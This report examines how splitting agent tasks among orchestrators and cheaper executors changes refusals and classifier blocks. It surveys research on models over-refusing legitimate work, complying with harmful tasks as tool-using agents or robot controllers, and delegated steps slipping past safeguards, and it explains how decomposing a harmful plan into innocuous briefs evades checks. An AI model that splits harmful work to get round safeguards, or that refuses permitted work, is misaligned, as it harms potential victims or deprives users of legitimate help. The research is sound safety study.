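# Whether splitting agent work across model tiers changes how frontier model safeguards respond

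## What are model tiers, split agent work and safeguards?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. Given a task, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file, searching the web or running a program. It receives the result as text and uses it to choose the next action. At each step, the model can take into account only the text in its context window, which is limited in length and holds its instructions, the conversation so far and the tool results.

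### Tiers

The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, sell them in ranges, and a model tier is one level of a range. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four tiers, with prices per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Claude Fable 5.2, meant for demanding reasoning and long agent work, costs $8 for text the model reads and $40 for text it writes. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2, and Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for bulk work such as sorting and extracting information, starts at $0.10 and $0.50, an eightieth of the top price. OpenAI's range is at least as wide. GPT-6 Astra costs a hundred times as much as GPT-6 Luna where OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists both in the same price table.

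Tiers can also differ in their safeguards, meaning anything that stops a model from helping with misuse. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company sets safeguards separately for each model and policy area, in line with what the model can do. Even Haiku 5.5, at the bottom of the range, has safety classifiers.

### Why developers split work

Agent developers often split a job among several models. The orchestrator is the model that holds the goal, makes the plan and hands out the steps. An executor is a model that carries out a step, and its brief is the text it receives from the orchestrator. These terms vary by source. Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics*, a software vendor's blog post, calls this arrangement "planner-executor" or "coordinator-worker", while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly write of a main agent and its subagents.

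*E³-Orch* (2026) describes the arrangement more formally. Each executor has a profile of its capabilities, cost and tools. The orchestrator proposes an intermediate objective, divides it into subtasks, works out which depend on others, and picks an executor for each. It then combines the results and either starts another round or gives a final answer. The orchestrator does not need to be a special kind of model. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) describes it as an ordinary agent with a favourable position in the flow of information. This description is useful here because safeguards also depend on what text reaches them.

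One reason to split agent work across model tiers is to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's own figures for a team in which Fable 5 planned and cheaper Sonnet 5 models did the work. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the team kept 96 percent of Fable 5's performance at 46 percent of the cost. In another arrangement, Sonnet 5 did the work and consulted Fable 5 about once per task. It reached about 92 percent of Fable 5's performance on the coding test SWE-bench Pro at 63 percent of the cost.

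Outside researchers have also found savings, though smaller ones. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) had a strong model divide each task into subgoals and a small model start the work. Claude Opus 5 took over when the small model's internal states resembled those of its past failures. On OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer through its screen, the best of these pairings completed 73.7 percent of tasks, compared with 72.9 percent for Opus 5 working throughout, and cost 19 percent less.

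Speed is another reason. Independent steps can run at the same time, so the whole set takes only as long as the slowest step, as Anthropic notes in its guide for developers.

Splitting work can also help keep the main agent's context window from filling up. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to delegation in its coding agent Codex, explains that test logs, search results and error messages can bury the user's requirements, and that a session can become less reliable as it fills up. A subagent can read that material in its own window and send back a summary. The guide warns that this uses more tokens in total, because every subagent does its own reading and reasoning. A split therefore saves money only if cheap models do enough of the work to offset the extra tokens.

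A developer can split work among agents without mixing model tiers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent that a developer defines runs by default on the same model as the conversation that started it, according to Anthropic.

### One job, three models

OpenAI's companion page, also titled *Subagents*, gives a harmless example in which an application's settings window fails to save. The example uses three helpers, each on a different model, but two are enough to follow what happens to the information.

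Suppose a developer tells a top-tier orchestrator that customers of a booking site can no longer save their settings, and asks for a fix before Thursday's release. The orchestrator briefs a cheap executor to find the code that runs when someone presses "Save". The executor reads forty files and returns a few lines explaining that the form sends one field under an old name and identifying the file that contains the error. The orchestrator then briefs a mid-tier executor to correct the field name in that file and run the tests. That executor makes the change and reports that the tests pass, and the orchestrator tells the developer.

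| Model | What it sees | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The developer's request, its own plan, two short reports | The contents of the forty files, the full test output |
| First executor | Its brief, the project's standing instructions, the files it opens | The customers' complaint, the deadline, the plan for a second step |
| Second executor | Its brief, the standing instructions, the file it edits, the test output | The complaint, the deadline, the first executor's search |

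The table follows the rules of Claude Code, where a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation. The parent passes down only the brief and gets back only the subagent's final message. Claude Code adds some background, usually the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code's state, and a subagent with access to the files can look for more. An orchestrator can also include the purpose of the job in the brief. The second executor in the example has no information about the customers because the orchestrator didn't need to mention them.

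However, Claude Code can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the entire conversation, and recent versions may do this without being asked. A fork works on part of the job but has the context for all of it, so knowing that a system uses several agents isn't enough to tell how much context each one has.

The orchestrator loses information too, so no model in the example has read everything. *Linglong Agent Service* points out that compressing an executor's results may discard important details.

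### The layers of safeguard

Developers combine several safeguards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of a government-backed review by outside experts, describes this strategy as "defence-in-depth", in which safeguards at several stages limit the damage when one fails. The update reports that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by a research institute for AI governance, lists five current practices. Two of them, filtering the training data and evaluating a model before release, happen before users send any requests. The other three, post-training, monitoring and access control, affect a request at several points.

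The request first passes through an input classifier, a separate program that checks text on its way to the model and can block it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results, so words the user never typed can trigger a block. When work is split, the check on an executor covers only what that executor reads. This includes its brief and open files but not the orchestrator's conversation with the user, unless the executor is a fork. An input classifier also can't assess the model's answer, because it runs before the answer is written.

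If the request gets through, the model may still decline it. Developers train models to do this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the examples of fine-tuning on sample refusals, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's judgements of answers) and constitutional methods, which train a model using written principles. The forum considers it an open question how robust such training is. The model decides whether to refuse based on the text in its context window. It can weigh a stated purpose against the rest of that text, but it cannot verify the purpose or see what other models have been asked as part of the same job.

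An output classifier evaluates the answer, often while the model is still writing it. What it can detect depends on how much of the conversation it receives with the answer. Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers" evaluated inputs and outputs separately. They reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent, but required 23.7 percent more computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an "exchange" classifier that replaced them and evaluates an answer together with the request that prompted it. In tests with human attackers, it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half compared with the first classifiers.

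Running the exchange classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic first screens exchanges with a probe that needs much less. The probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation, instead of the text. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the classifier. The complete system adds about 1 percent to the compute used, and in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries. Because the probe works on both sides of the exchange, it doesn't fit neatly into the sequence of input, model and output. The system still checks only one exchange at a time, so it doesn't cover what the user does with an answer or which other answers it is later combined with.

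Companies can also analyse usage after the fact. A human or automated analyst can combine many requests from the same account and look for a pattern that no single request reveals. A stateful monitor attempts something similar while the requests are still coming in, whereas later analysis comes too late to stop the model from answering. A company's records also cover only its own service, so it has no record of a step that a user sends to a rival's model or to an open-weight model running on the user's own machine. Open-weight models matter here because the International AI Safety Report puts them less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

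Access limits differ from other safeguards because they apply to people and organisations and take effect before anyone sends a request. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) defines them as measures that govern who can use a model. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Cyber and the life-sciences model GPT-6 Rosalind under "Trusted Access", and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as equal to Fable 5 in capability but without the classifiers. Providers grant this access based on credentials rather than tasks, so they cannot know what an approved customer will ask for. Nor does an access limit stop a rejected applicant from using other models on the market.

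### Refusal, block and fallback

Strictly, a refusal is the model's own decision to decline a request, while a block comes from a classifier, regardless of what the model would have said. After a block, the system may use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model instead of leaving it unanswered. Researchers call the refusal or blocking of a legitimate request over-refusal.

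Researchers often count these outcomes together, and the software makes this easy. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic's programming interface labels both refusals and blocks as "refusal". A second field can name the kind of classifier involved, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, it may be empty. A researcher who counts only the label will get a total for the whole system, without learning whether the model or a classifier produced each refusal or block.

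Fallback causes the opposite problem, because the user does get an answer, but from a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators of Fable 5 had to choose between scoring such cases as failures and accepting the weaker model's answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallback on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score, while accepting the answers gives a score that doesn't show where fallback occurred. Fallback is even harder to account for when work is split among agents, since, as Bricken and colleagues note, only the agent whose request was blocked changes model.

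Here, a split task counts as refused if a model declined at least one of its steps. The refusal rate is the share of tasks refused.

### Two questions

Suppose researchers give a model a complete task in a single request, called a whole-task prompt, and record the outcome. They then divide the task into steps and give the steps to the same model in separate requests. If the refusal rate changes, the division caused it, because the model and its safeguards are the same. Next, they keep the same steps but give some of them to models from other tiers. Any further change comes from the models. A cheaper model may have different refusal training or classifiers. It may also fail at a step, which lowers the success rate without triggering any safeguard.

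Splitting a task may change what safeguards refuse or block, and once the task is split, the choice of which tiers carry out the steps may make a further difference. A test that only compares one strong model given the whole task with a mixed team changes both things at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

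## Why might splitting a task change whether a model refuses?

Splitting a task changes the text each safeguard receives, and the missing-context account explains differences in refusals by this alone. In this account, a safeguard estimates from the text how likely the work is to cause harm, then refuses or blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. Both a model's trained refusal and a classifier fit this description, although their estimates and thresholds may differ.

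### Two predictions

Suppose an executor receives the text of one step but not the rest of the task, its context. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the effect on the estimate. In terms of odds (the number of harmful cases for each legitimate one), it reads:

odds of harm given the step and its context = odds of harm given the step alone × likelihood ratio of the context

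The likelihood ratio is how often that context accompanies the step in harmful work, divided by how often it does in legitimate work. If the ratio is above 1, the context is incriminating and losing it lowers the estimated probability of harm, while a ratio below 1 means the context suggests legitimate work and losing it raises the estimate. The decision whether to refuse changes only if the threshold lies between the estimates with and without the context.

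These two examples use invented numbers and assume that a safeguard refuses when the chance of harm is above 20 percent. In the first, someone tells a model about a plan to send false bills to elderly people and asks for everything the plan needs, including a blank invoice. Among requests for a blank invoice with no other context, 1 in 100 serves a fraud, so the odds of harm are 1 to 99. Talk of cheating elderly people is 900 times as common in the fraudulent requests as in the honest ones, which raises the odds to 900 to 99, or about a 90 percent chance of harm. A safeguard that reads the whole plan therefore refuses, while one that reads only the request for an invoice puts the chance at 1 percent and allows it.

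In the second example, an IT manager with written approval from the company's director wants to check whether staff use weak passwords. The executor's brief is only to compare a file of passwords with a list of common ones. Of 100 bare requests like this, 30 come from intruders, which is above the safeguard's threshold. Details such as the director's approval are six times as common in legitimate requests as in harmful ones. Including them changes the odds that the request is harmful from 30:70 to 30:420, which lowers the probability from 30 percent to about 7 percent. The safeguard therefore stops the brief, though it would have allowed the manager's full request.

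So splitting a harmful task should lower refusals, and splitting a legitimate task with suspicious-looking steps should raise them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured a sharp drop in refusals with a benchmark called DecompBench, which fits the first prediction. A test by the software firm Quesma fits the second. A classifier blocked three legitimate security tasks on every delegated attempt, although the same model solved them six times out of six when asked directly. The test's author suspected that missing context caused the blocks but could not prove it.

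Even a well-written brief can leave out context that matters to whether a model refuses. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a brief state the exact question, the files and tools the subagent may use, the answer format, the success criteria and when to stop, but it doesn't list who wants the work done or why.

The orchestrator still has the full context, so it may refuse even if no executor would, and how it divides the work can affect whether it does. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports a test of 80 risky computer tasks with GPT-5 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen. The orchestrator refused 5 tasks when it handed out very small steps and 15 when it handed out the whole job at once. The researchers think this is because writing out a complete plan puts the full risky sequence into words. That explanation also fits the missing-context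 account, since an orchestrator's own plan is part of the text it reads.

### Does context move refusals in the expected direction?

The account assumes that incriminating context raises a safeguard's estimate and reassuring context lowers it. Some evidence supports this. According to *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), models often answered seemingly harmless questions when the user gave a benign motive, but refused in various ways when the motive was malicious. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help getting around a rule. When answering required no dangerous knowledge, models helped with 7.1 percent of ordinary cases and 40.4 percent of cases where the context undermined the rule, for example by showing that it was unjust or absurd. Context made a large difference, but models still didn't help with most of the second group.

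The evidence from security work is more mixed. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) contains 430 tasks about software vulnerabilities, each with three phases: explaining the flaw, writing a proof of concept that triggers it, and writing an exploit that uses it for an attack. On 50 tasks, the researchers added a legitimate purpose, such as university coursework or an authorised test for a client. Claude Opus 5.5 then complied with 37.0 to 50.7 percent of the safe requests, depending on the purpose, down from 53.4 percent when no purpose was given. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, while three other models hardly changed.

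A stated purpose that would reassure a person can therefore make a safeguard stricter, perhaps because mentioning a client's security test identifies the request as security work more clearly than it shows that the work is authorised. The second prediction holds only if the lost context would have made the safeguard less strict. These stated purposes did not have that effect with Opus 5.5.

Another test is to split a task but let the model keep the whole history. If missing context causes the fall in refusals on harmful tasks, the fall should then disappear. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared direct cybersecurity requests with dialogues that worked through the same tasks in stages, using eight models and 75 requests, a third of them benign. Full compliance fell from 74.2 percent with direct requests to 57.2 percent with staged dialogues, and it fell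 in six of the eight models. Among answers that changed from compliance to refusal, 54 percent referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5 percent of those that stayed compliant. This suggests that some models had considered the stages together. However, compliance with benign requests also fell, from 199 to 180 out of 200, even though those histories should have contained nothing incriminating. The last turn also asked for another version of the work, so the division into stages was not the only change.

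In a smaller experiment, Saebo and colleagues found that history had almost no effect on the total number of refusals. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 44 of 150 phases when each started fresh and 41 when it carried over its work from earlier phases. This is compatible with the missing-context account, because the purpose of an exploit is already clear from the request and context adds little. Within these totals, the model's own refusals rose from 1 to 6 with the history, while the provider's blocks fell from 43 to 35. These are small numbers from a single run.

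Explaining refusals by a single estimate and a single threshold may also be too simple. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examined the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Across tasks, refusals of harmful requests shared one direction, meaning a common pattern of change in the activations. Over-refusals followed patterns that depended on the kind of task, such as translation or decryption. Removing the shared direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent and reduced over-refusals by less. If larger models work similarly, a brief could trigger over-refusal by turning part of a job into a different kind of task, and the loss of reassuring context would explain only some of the rise in refusals.

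### More steps, more chances to refuse

Splitting a task can make a refusal more likely even if no step looks more suspicious than before. If a model refuses each step independently with probability p, the chance of at least one refusal in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a refusal rate of 1 percent per step, that chance is 26 percent over 30 steps and 63 percent over 100. To keep it at 1 percent for a 30-step job, the model could refuse only about one step in 3,000.

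The same formula applies to harmful tasks. If a model refuses 90 percent of harmful tasks when it sees them whole, it needs to refuse only 21 percent of the steps to stop the same share of tasks when each is split into ten. These repeated chances to refuse work against the first prediction, so if refusals fall sharply after a split, the refusal rate per step has fallen even further.

A single agent also works in many steps, and safeguards may check each one. A split job and a single agent's job may therefore both go through many more checks than one question in a chat. Repeated checks can explain a difference between the two jobs only if the split job goes through more of them.

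Refusals are probably not independent, because they depend more on the request than on chance. When Yang and colleagues repeated requests under identical conditions, the results differed on whether the model fully complied in only 5 to 13 percent of cases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check on benign prompts that models had refused. When each prompt was sampled four times, 2 to 14 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals and compliance. Resending a refused step is therefore unlikely to help.

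The steps of one job also tend to share a subject, a vocabulary and a classifier, so refusals should cluster in certain jobs. If the model refuses 1 percent of steps overall, the share of 30-step jobs with at least one refusal can range from 1 percent, when the model refuses every step of some jobs and no step of the others, to 30 percent, when no job has more than one refused step. The formula's 26 percent is near the top of that range, so clustering could bring the real figure far below it.

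The outcome of one step can also directly affect later steps. In another part of the experiment by Yang and colleagues, models fully complied with 75.3 percent of ambiguous requests asked directly, but with only 57.8 percent when the history contained earlier refusals of the same request. A refusal may make any model that can read it, such as a fork, more likely to refuse too.

### Rival explanations

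Missing context is not the only thing that distinguishes a delegated step from a direct request.

The executor may respond differently because the brief comes from another model. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, such as a rival's position at work. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal were 2.0 to 2.2 times as high, depending on the type of request, and 1.4 times as high for control requests unrelated to power. (Doubling the odds turns a refusal rate of 20 percent into 33 percent.) These were single messages with a stated identity, though, and an executor may treat a brief from its own orchestrator differently.

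Other studies point towards less caution. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that models disclose more personal data when they believe the recipient is an agent. It proposes that this happens because models were trained to protect privacy using conversations with people, with no comparable training for conversations with agents. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 hazardous tasks, first alone and then in pairs where one copy could delegate to another. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 31 percent of the tasks when working alone, but in pairs the second copy fully carried out its instructions on 78 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate instead fell from 20 percent to 4 percent.

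The pairs don't isolate the effect of the sender, because the second copy also lacked context, having read only the instruction it received. The first copy was also under pressure to perform, and when the researchers removed that pressure, DeepSeek's figure fell from 78 to 47 percent. It is still unclear whether a model is generally stricter or more lenient with another model.

Working as an agent may also weaken a model's trained refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight open-weight models responded to the same harmful requests in conversation and as agents with tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models worked as agents. Instructions written for an agent made little difference by themselves, but access to relevant tools lowered refusals in all eight models,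 even when the researchers told the models to answer in prose.

The researchers looked for the cause in the models' activations. With tools present, the models could still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, but they refused only at a higher level of perceived harm. In the two-stage description, missing context lowers the estimate of harm, whereas tools raise the threshold for refusing. Some of the measured gap may come from the scoring, since the researchers used another model to judge conversations but looked for tool calls in the agent setting.

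Whether a model refuses can change even when it has the same information. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on dangerous household instructions. In text, the models refused 73 to 84 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers framed the request. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused 18 to 25 percent of the time. For three tasks in which an object made the action dangerous, the researchers gave the models the same list of objects in both settings. The models refused 172 of 210 of these requests in text and none when they controlled the robot, so missing information can't explain that difference.

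Finally, the executor may have different classifiers. Provider filters and fallbacks produced 99.5 percent of the closed models' refusals in Saebo and colleagues' main experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all 430 requests for a proof of concept, while GPT-5.6 Terra, a neighbouring tier, refused 41. The balance between blocks and refusals also varies. Among the models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, only Claude Opus 5 had a substantial rate of blocks.

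The explanations can be true together, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Harmful task after splitting | Legitimate task after splitting | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Fewer refusals | More refusals | The change disappears when the brief includes the full context |
| Repetition | More refusals | More refusals | The rate rises with the number of checks |
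| Brief comes from a model | Direction unsettled | Direction unsettled | The same brief gets a different response when it appears to come from a person |
| Agent setting | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, if any | A single model with the same tools shows the same change |
| Different classifiers | Depends on the executor | Depends on the executor | The change disappears when one model does every step |

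Missing context should make a model refuse fewer harmful tasks and more legitimate ones. An agent setting can explain only the first effect, so refusals of legitimate tasks are especially useful for distinguishing the two explanations.

A researcher could use Claude Code to separate the effect of missing context from most other explanations by giving the same step to an ordinary subagent and to a fork, with the same model and tools. An orchestrator starts both, but only the fork inherits the earlier conversation. If the two refuse at different rates, the inherited text is the likely cause, although the greater length of the fork's context could also matter.

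### Is answering a harmless step a failure?

The executor in the invoice example arguably did nothing wrong. If it had refused based on the text it had, it would have turned away 99 honest people for every fraudster. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) made a related point in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Drawing on experiments with the models of that time, they argued that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm without producing anything malicious.

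The objection is right about the executor, but it doesn't show that the system is safe. A system has a gap when each model decides correctly given the text it has, but the overall result is still bad. Training the executor to refuse blank invoices would reduce the gap only by making it wrongly refuse a great many requests.

Splitting a task can also cause legitimate work to be refused. In the password example, the brief alone suggested a 30 percent chance of harm, so stopping the work was consistent with the threshold, but the manager didn't get the check. Maskey and colleagues define over-refusal as an error, which is reasonable when a model has the whole request. When a step is delegated, the fault may instead lie in the brief, which in this case left out the director's approval.

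The objection also doesn't excuse an orchestrator that reads the whole fraud plan and divides it up. That model made an error even if each step is harmless, because it had the incriminating text. If a person or a model without safeguards divides the task, the whole plan may never pass through a safeguard.

Measurements can be distorted if they don't separate harmless work from harmful work that looks safe. In the paired tests by Ying and colleagues, the second copy of GPT-5 fully carried out its instructions on 37 percent of the tasks, but the first copy had passed on harmful intent in only 2 percent. So in at least 35 percent of the tasks, the second copy completed an instruction that the study's own scoring classed as safe. The researchers take this as a sign that the first copy often failed to remove the harm, but it could also mean that the second copy did harmless work. Settling this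 would require checking whether the finished pieces achieve the original harmful goal.

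## How much do refusals depend on the form of a request when nothing is split?

Even when a single model handles a whole task, its refusal rate depends on whether it describes an action or performs it, on its instructions and tools, and sometimes on an irrelevant object in a picture. Researchers who split tasks often change some of these conditions too, so a drop in refusals counts as an effect of splitting only if it is larger than the drop those changes produce by themselves.

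### Describing an action and carrying it out

The robot experiments by Sun and colleagues, described earlier, compared six settings. They tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the same five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. For each model and task, the researchers collected ten answers in each text setting and ran five trials with each way of controlling a simulated robot.

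| Setting | What the model does | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text, ordinary user | Gives step-by-step instructions | 73% |
| Text, robot role | Writes a plan for a robot that it supposedly controls | 84% |
| Code | Writes a program that moves the objects, without seeing images | 25% |
| Gripper | Looks at camera images and positions the gripper | 19% |
| Gripper with object list | Does the same, with the objects named in its prompt | 18% |
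| Joints | Looks at camera images and sets the angle of each joint | 19% |

Models refused more often when the prompt only cast them as a robot, and much less often when they controlled one, so the role alone can't explain the drop in refusals. This fits Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that access to tools lowered refusals while instructions written for an agent made little difference. The drop doesn't depend on camera images either, since it had already appeared in the code setting.

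The pooled rates hide a reversal on one task, in which the model had to stab whichever object on the table wasn't bread, and the only other object was a baby doll. Both Claude models complied every time an ordinary user asked for this in text, but across all models this task had the most refusals under gripper control, 18 in 35 trials. The setting changed which tasks the models refused as well as how many.

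Results on a physical robot were similar. Six models with gripper control refused 18 percent of 612 trials, compared with 19 percent in simulation. Three models with joint control refused 41 percent of 252 trials, compared with 31 percent in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest contrast with text, refusing every text request but none of its trials on the physical robot.

Of 214 safety refusals on the physical robot, only 12 came after the model had started the task. In 11 of those 12, the warning sign was already visible in the first image. The researchers conclude that models check for harm at the start and rarely again. If so, a job divided into separate requests could get more checks than one long run, because every request is a new start.

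The study used only one wording per task, so another wording might produce a larger or smaller gap. The researchers also relied on another model to label refusals in simulation.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, found a related gap in agents that operate phones by tapping and typing. They derived misuse tasks such as harassment, fraud and fake reviews from six laws and regulations and from published violations. They then built agents on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and tested them in three ways:

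- In the single-step test, an agent received one of 1,381 instructions, and the researchers checked whether it recognised the harm and refused.
- In the trajectory test, they compared the agent's choice at each step of 144 tasks with a recording from a real phone.
- In the real-device test, five models attempted 50 tasks from start to finish on a phone.

The instructions used plain language and no jailbreak. On the real phone, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 of the 50 tasks and the small open-weight model GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed 39. Three of the open-weight models never refused.

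The single-step test measures refusals, while the trajectory test measures task success. An agent can fail a task without refusing it, for example by tapping the wrong button, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how extra steps affect refusals.

A more direct comparison uses the same instructions but changes what the model is asked to do with them. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B identified 68.8 percent of the instructions as harmful when asked to judge them, but carried out almost all of them when it received them as tasks. Missing context can't explain the difference, because the model had the instructions both times. However, 68.8 percent isn't a refusal rate for chat, because asking about harm directs the model's attention to it in a way that an ordinary request doesn't.

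The researchers also found that the model's neurons associated with safety were far less active when an instruction came as a task than when it came as a question about harm. Strengthening these neurons' influence restored refusals with little extra computing, which supports the idea that the model contained the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it when acting.

Some of the phone tasks resemble split work because their harm comes from repetition. One report about a business competitor may be harmless, but hundreds of coordinated reports are abuse. The agent in this study had the whole instruction, so it could have refused at the outset. An executor given only one of the reports to file would not have that opportunity.

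The evaluation platform Arena also found that models complied more often when they began with a tool call rather than text, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Arena tested 15 open-weight models on 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, running each request five times per model in a sandbox without internet access. The models complied in about 15 percent of all runs, in 26.9 percent of those that began with a tool call, and in 2.1 percent of those that began with text.

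Arena's figures can't show whether making agents write before they act would prevent most of the harm. A model that is about to refuse usually begins with text, so starting with text may be a result of the decision to refuse rather than a cause of it.

In 29.5 percent of cases, the model acted once before it finally refused. A researcher who reads only the final answer would count these cases as refusals, even though part of the task may be done.

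### One extra object

The planner experiments in *Refusals That Bend* (Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller change, adding one everyday object to a photograph. Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model made for planning robot tasks, received an instruction, a photograph of the surroundings and written safety rules. The model refused 846 of 1,121 unsafe tasks. For each refused task, the researchers used an image editor to add an object to the photograph, then asked again. The object could not be a sign or label, and it could not make the task safe.

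The researchers proposed twenty objects to add to the photograph for each of the 846 tasks, and at least one object turned the refusal into compliance for 20.2 percent of the tasks. Each task therefore had many chances to change. Averaged over all tasks and objects, adding one object reversed the refusal 5.68 percent of the time. Asking again with the original photograph reversed it only 0.24 percent of the time, so random variation explains little of the effect.

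The reversals were concentrated in certain tasks. If every task had been equally easy to reverse, twenty tries per task at a 5.68 percent success rate would have reversed about 69 percent of them, more than three times the share the researchers found. Objects from a fixed everyday list worked about as often as objects chosen for the task.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, refusals depended on how visible the danger was. They held best when the instruction stated the hazard or the photograph showed it, and were easiest to reverse when the hazard arose only from the combination of the two. This is relevant to split work because the instruction for a step and the facts that make it dangerous may go to different models. The planner in this experiment had both and still changed its answer.

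The researchers tested only tasks that the planner refused at first, so the results don't show how often an extra object would have turned compliance into refusal. A splitting study that begins with tasks a model refuses when they aren't split has the same bias, because it can't detect refusals that splitting causes.

### A check and a way to refuse

Developers can also increase refusals without changing the request or the model. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOSAIC, a procedure for agents that use tools. At each turn, the agent makes a plan and may write a separate safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer, or uses a refusal tool that ends the task with a stated reason.

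The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs malicious tasks with benign ones of similar difficulty. Neither model had additional training. The only differences were the presence of the refusal tool and a prompt that described the procedure.

| Model and measure | Ordinary agent | With check and refusal tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmful tasks refused | 0% | 92% |
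| GPT-4o, benign tasks refused | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, average harm score | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, harmful tasks refused | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5, benign tasks refused | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-5, average harm score | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The rise in GPT-5's refusal rate from 0 to 91 percent probably overstates how much its behaviour changed. Without the refusal tool, GPT-5 scored 0.68 on the benign tasks but only 0.11 on the harmful ones, so it was already holding back on many harmful tasks in ways that didn't count as refusals. The tool gave it a clear way to stop, but its harm score fell by only 0.05. GPT-4o's harm score fell by more than three quarters, so the procedure substantially changed that model's behaviour.

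Most of the additional refusals were correct, but the agents also refused about a fifth to a quarter of the benign tasks. The procedure seems to lower the threshold described earlier, so a model refuses at a lower estimated probability of harm and rejects more harmful and benign tasks.

An experiment with the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B helps separate the effect of the check from that of the refusal tool. The model refused 87 percent of harmful tasks after training with both, and 59 percent after training with the tool but no separate check. The 59 percent figure comes from one training run, but it is below the range of 75 to 94 percent that the researchers saw when they repeated the full training six times. The model also refused more benign tasks with the check (15 percent) than without it (7 percent).

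Adding the procedure doesn't always make a model stricter. Agarwal and colleagues trained Phi-4, a cautious model from Microsoft, with a judge that favored helpful answers in borderline cases. Its refusals of benign tasks fell from 43 to 19 percent, and its refusals of harmful tasks fell from 94 to 88 percent. So if an orchestrator and an executor ran on the same model with different instructions, either one could be the stricter.

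### Why the kind of task matters

The activation study by Maskey and colleagues found that patterns of over-refusal depend on the kind of task. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to translate texts, decrypt them, rephrase them, assess their sentiment or use them as sources for an answer. Some of the texts contained alarming language even though the task was legitimate, such as translating a question about a poisonous gas.

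The researchers calculated a direction for harmful refusals from the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests it refused and on benign requests it answered. They calculated a second direction the same way, replacing the harmful requests with benign ones that the model refused. In the middle layers, the two directions had a similarity of 0.41, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, so the two kinds of refusal overlap only partly.

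The model's activations also differed far more clearly by kind of task than by whether the model refused. By the sixth layer, a simple classifier could identify from them, with 99 percent accuracy, which of the five tasks the model was doing. Activations for translation requests that the model wrongly refused stayed close to those for translation requests it answered, rather than moving towards those for harmful requests. A correction tailored to each kind of task removed all the wrong refusals and preserved more of the proper ones than a single correction for all tasks.

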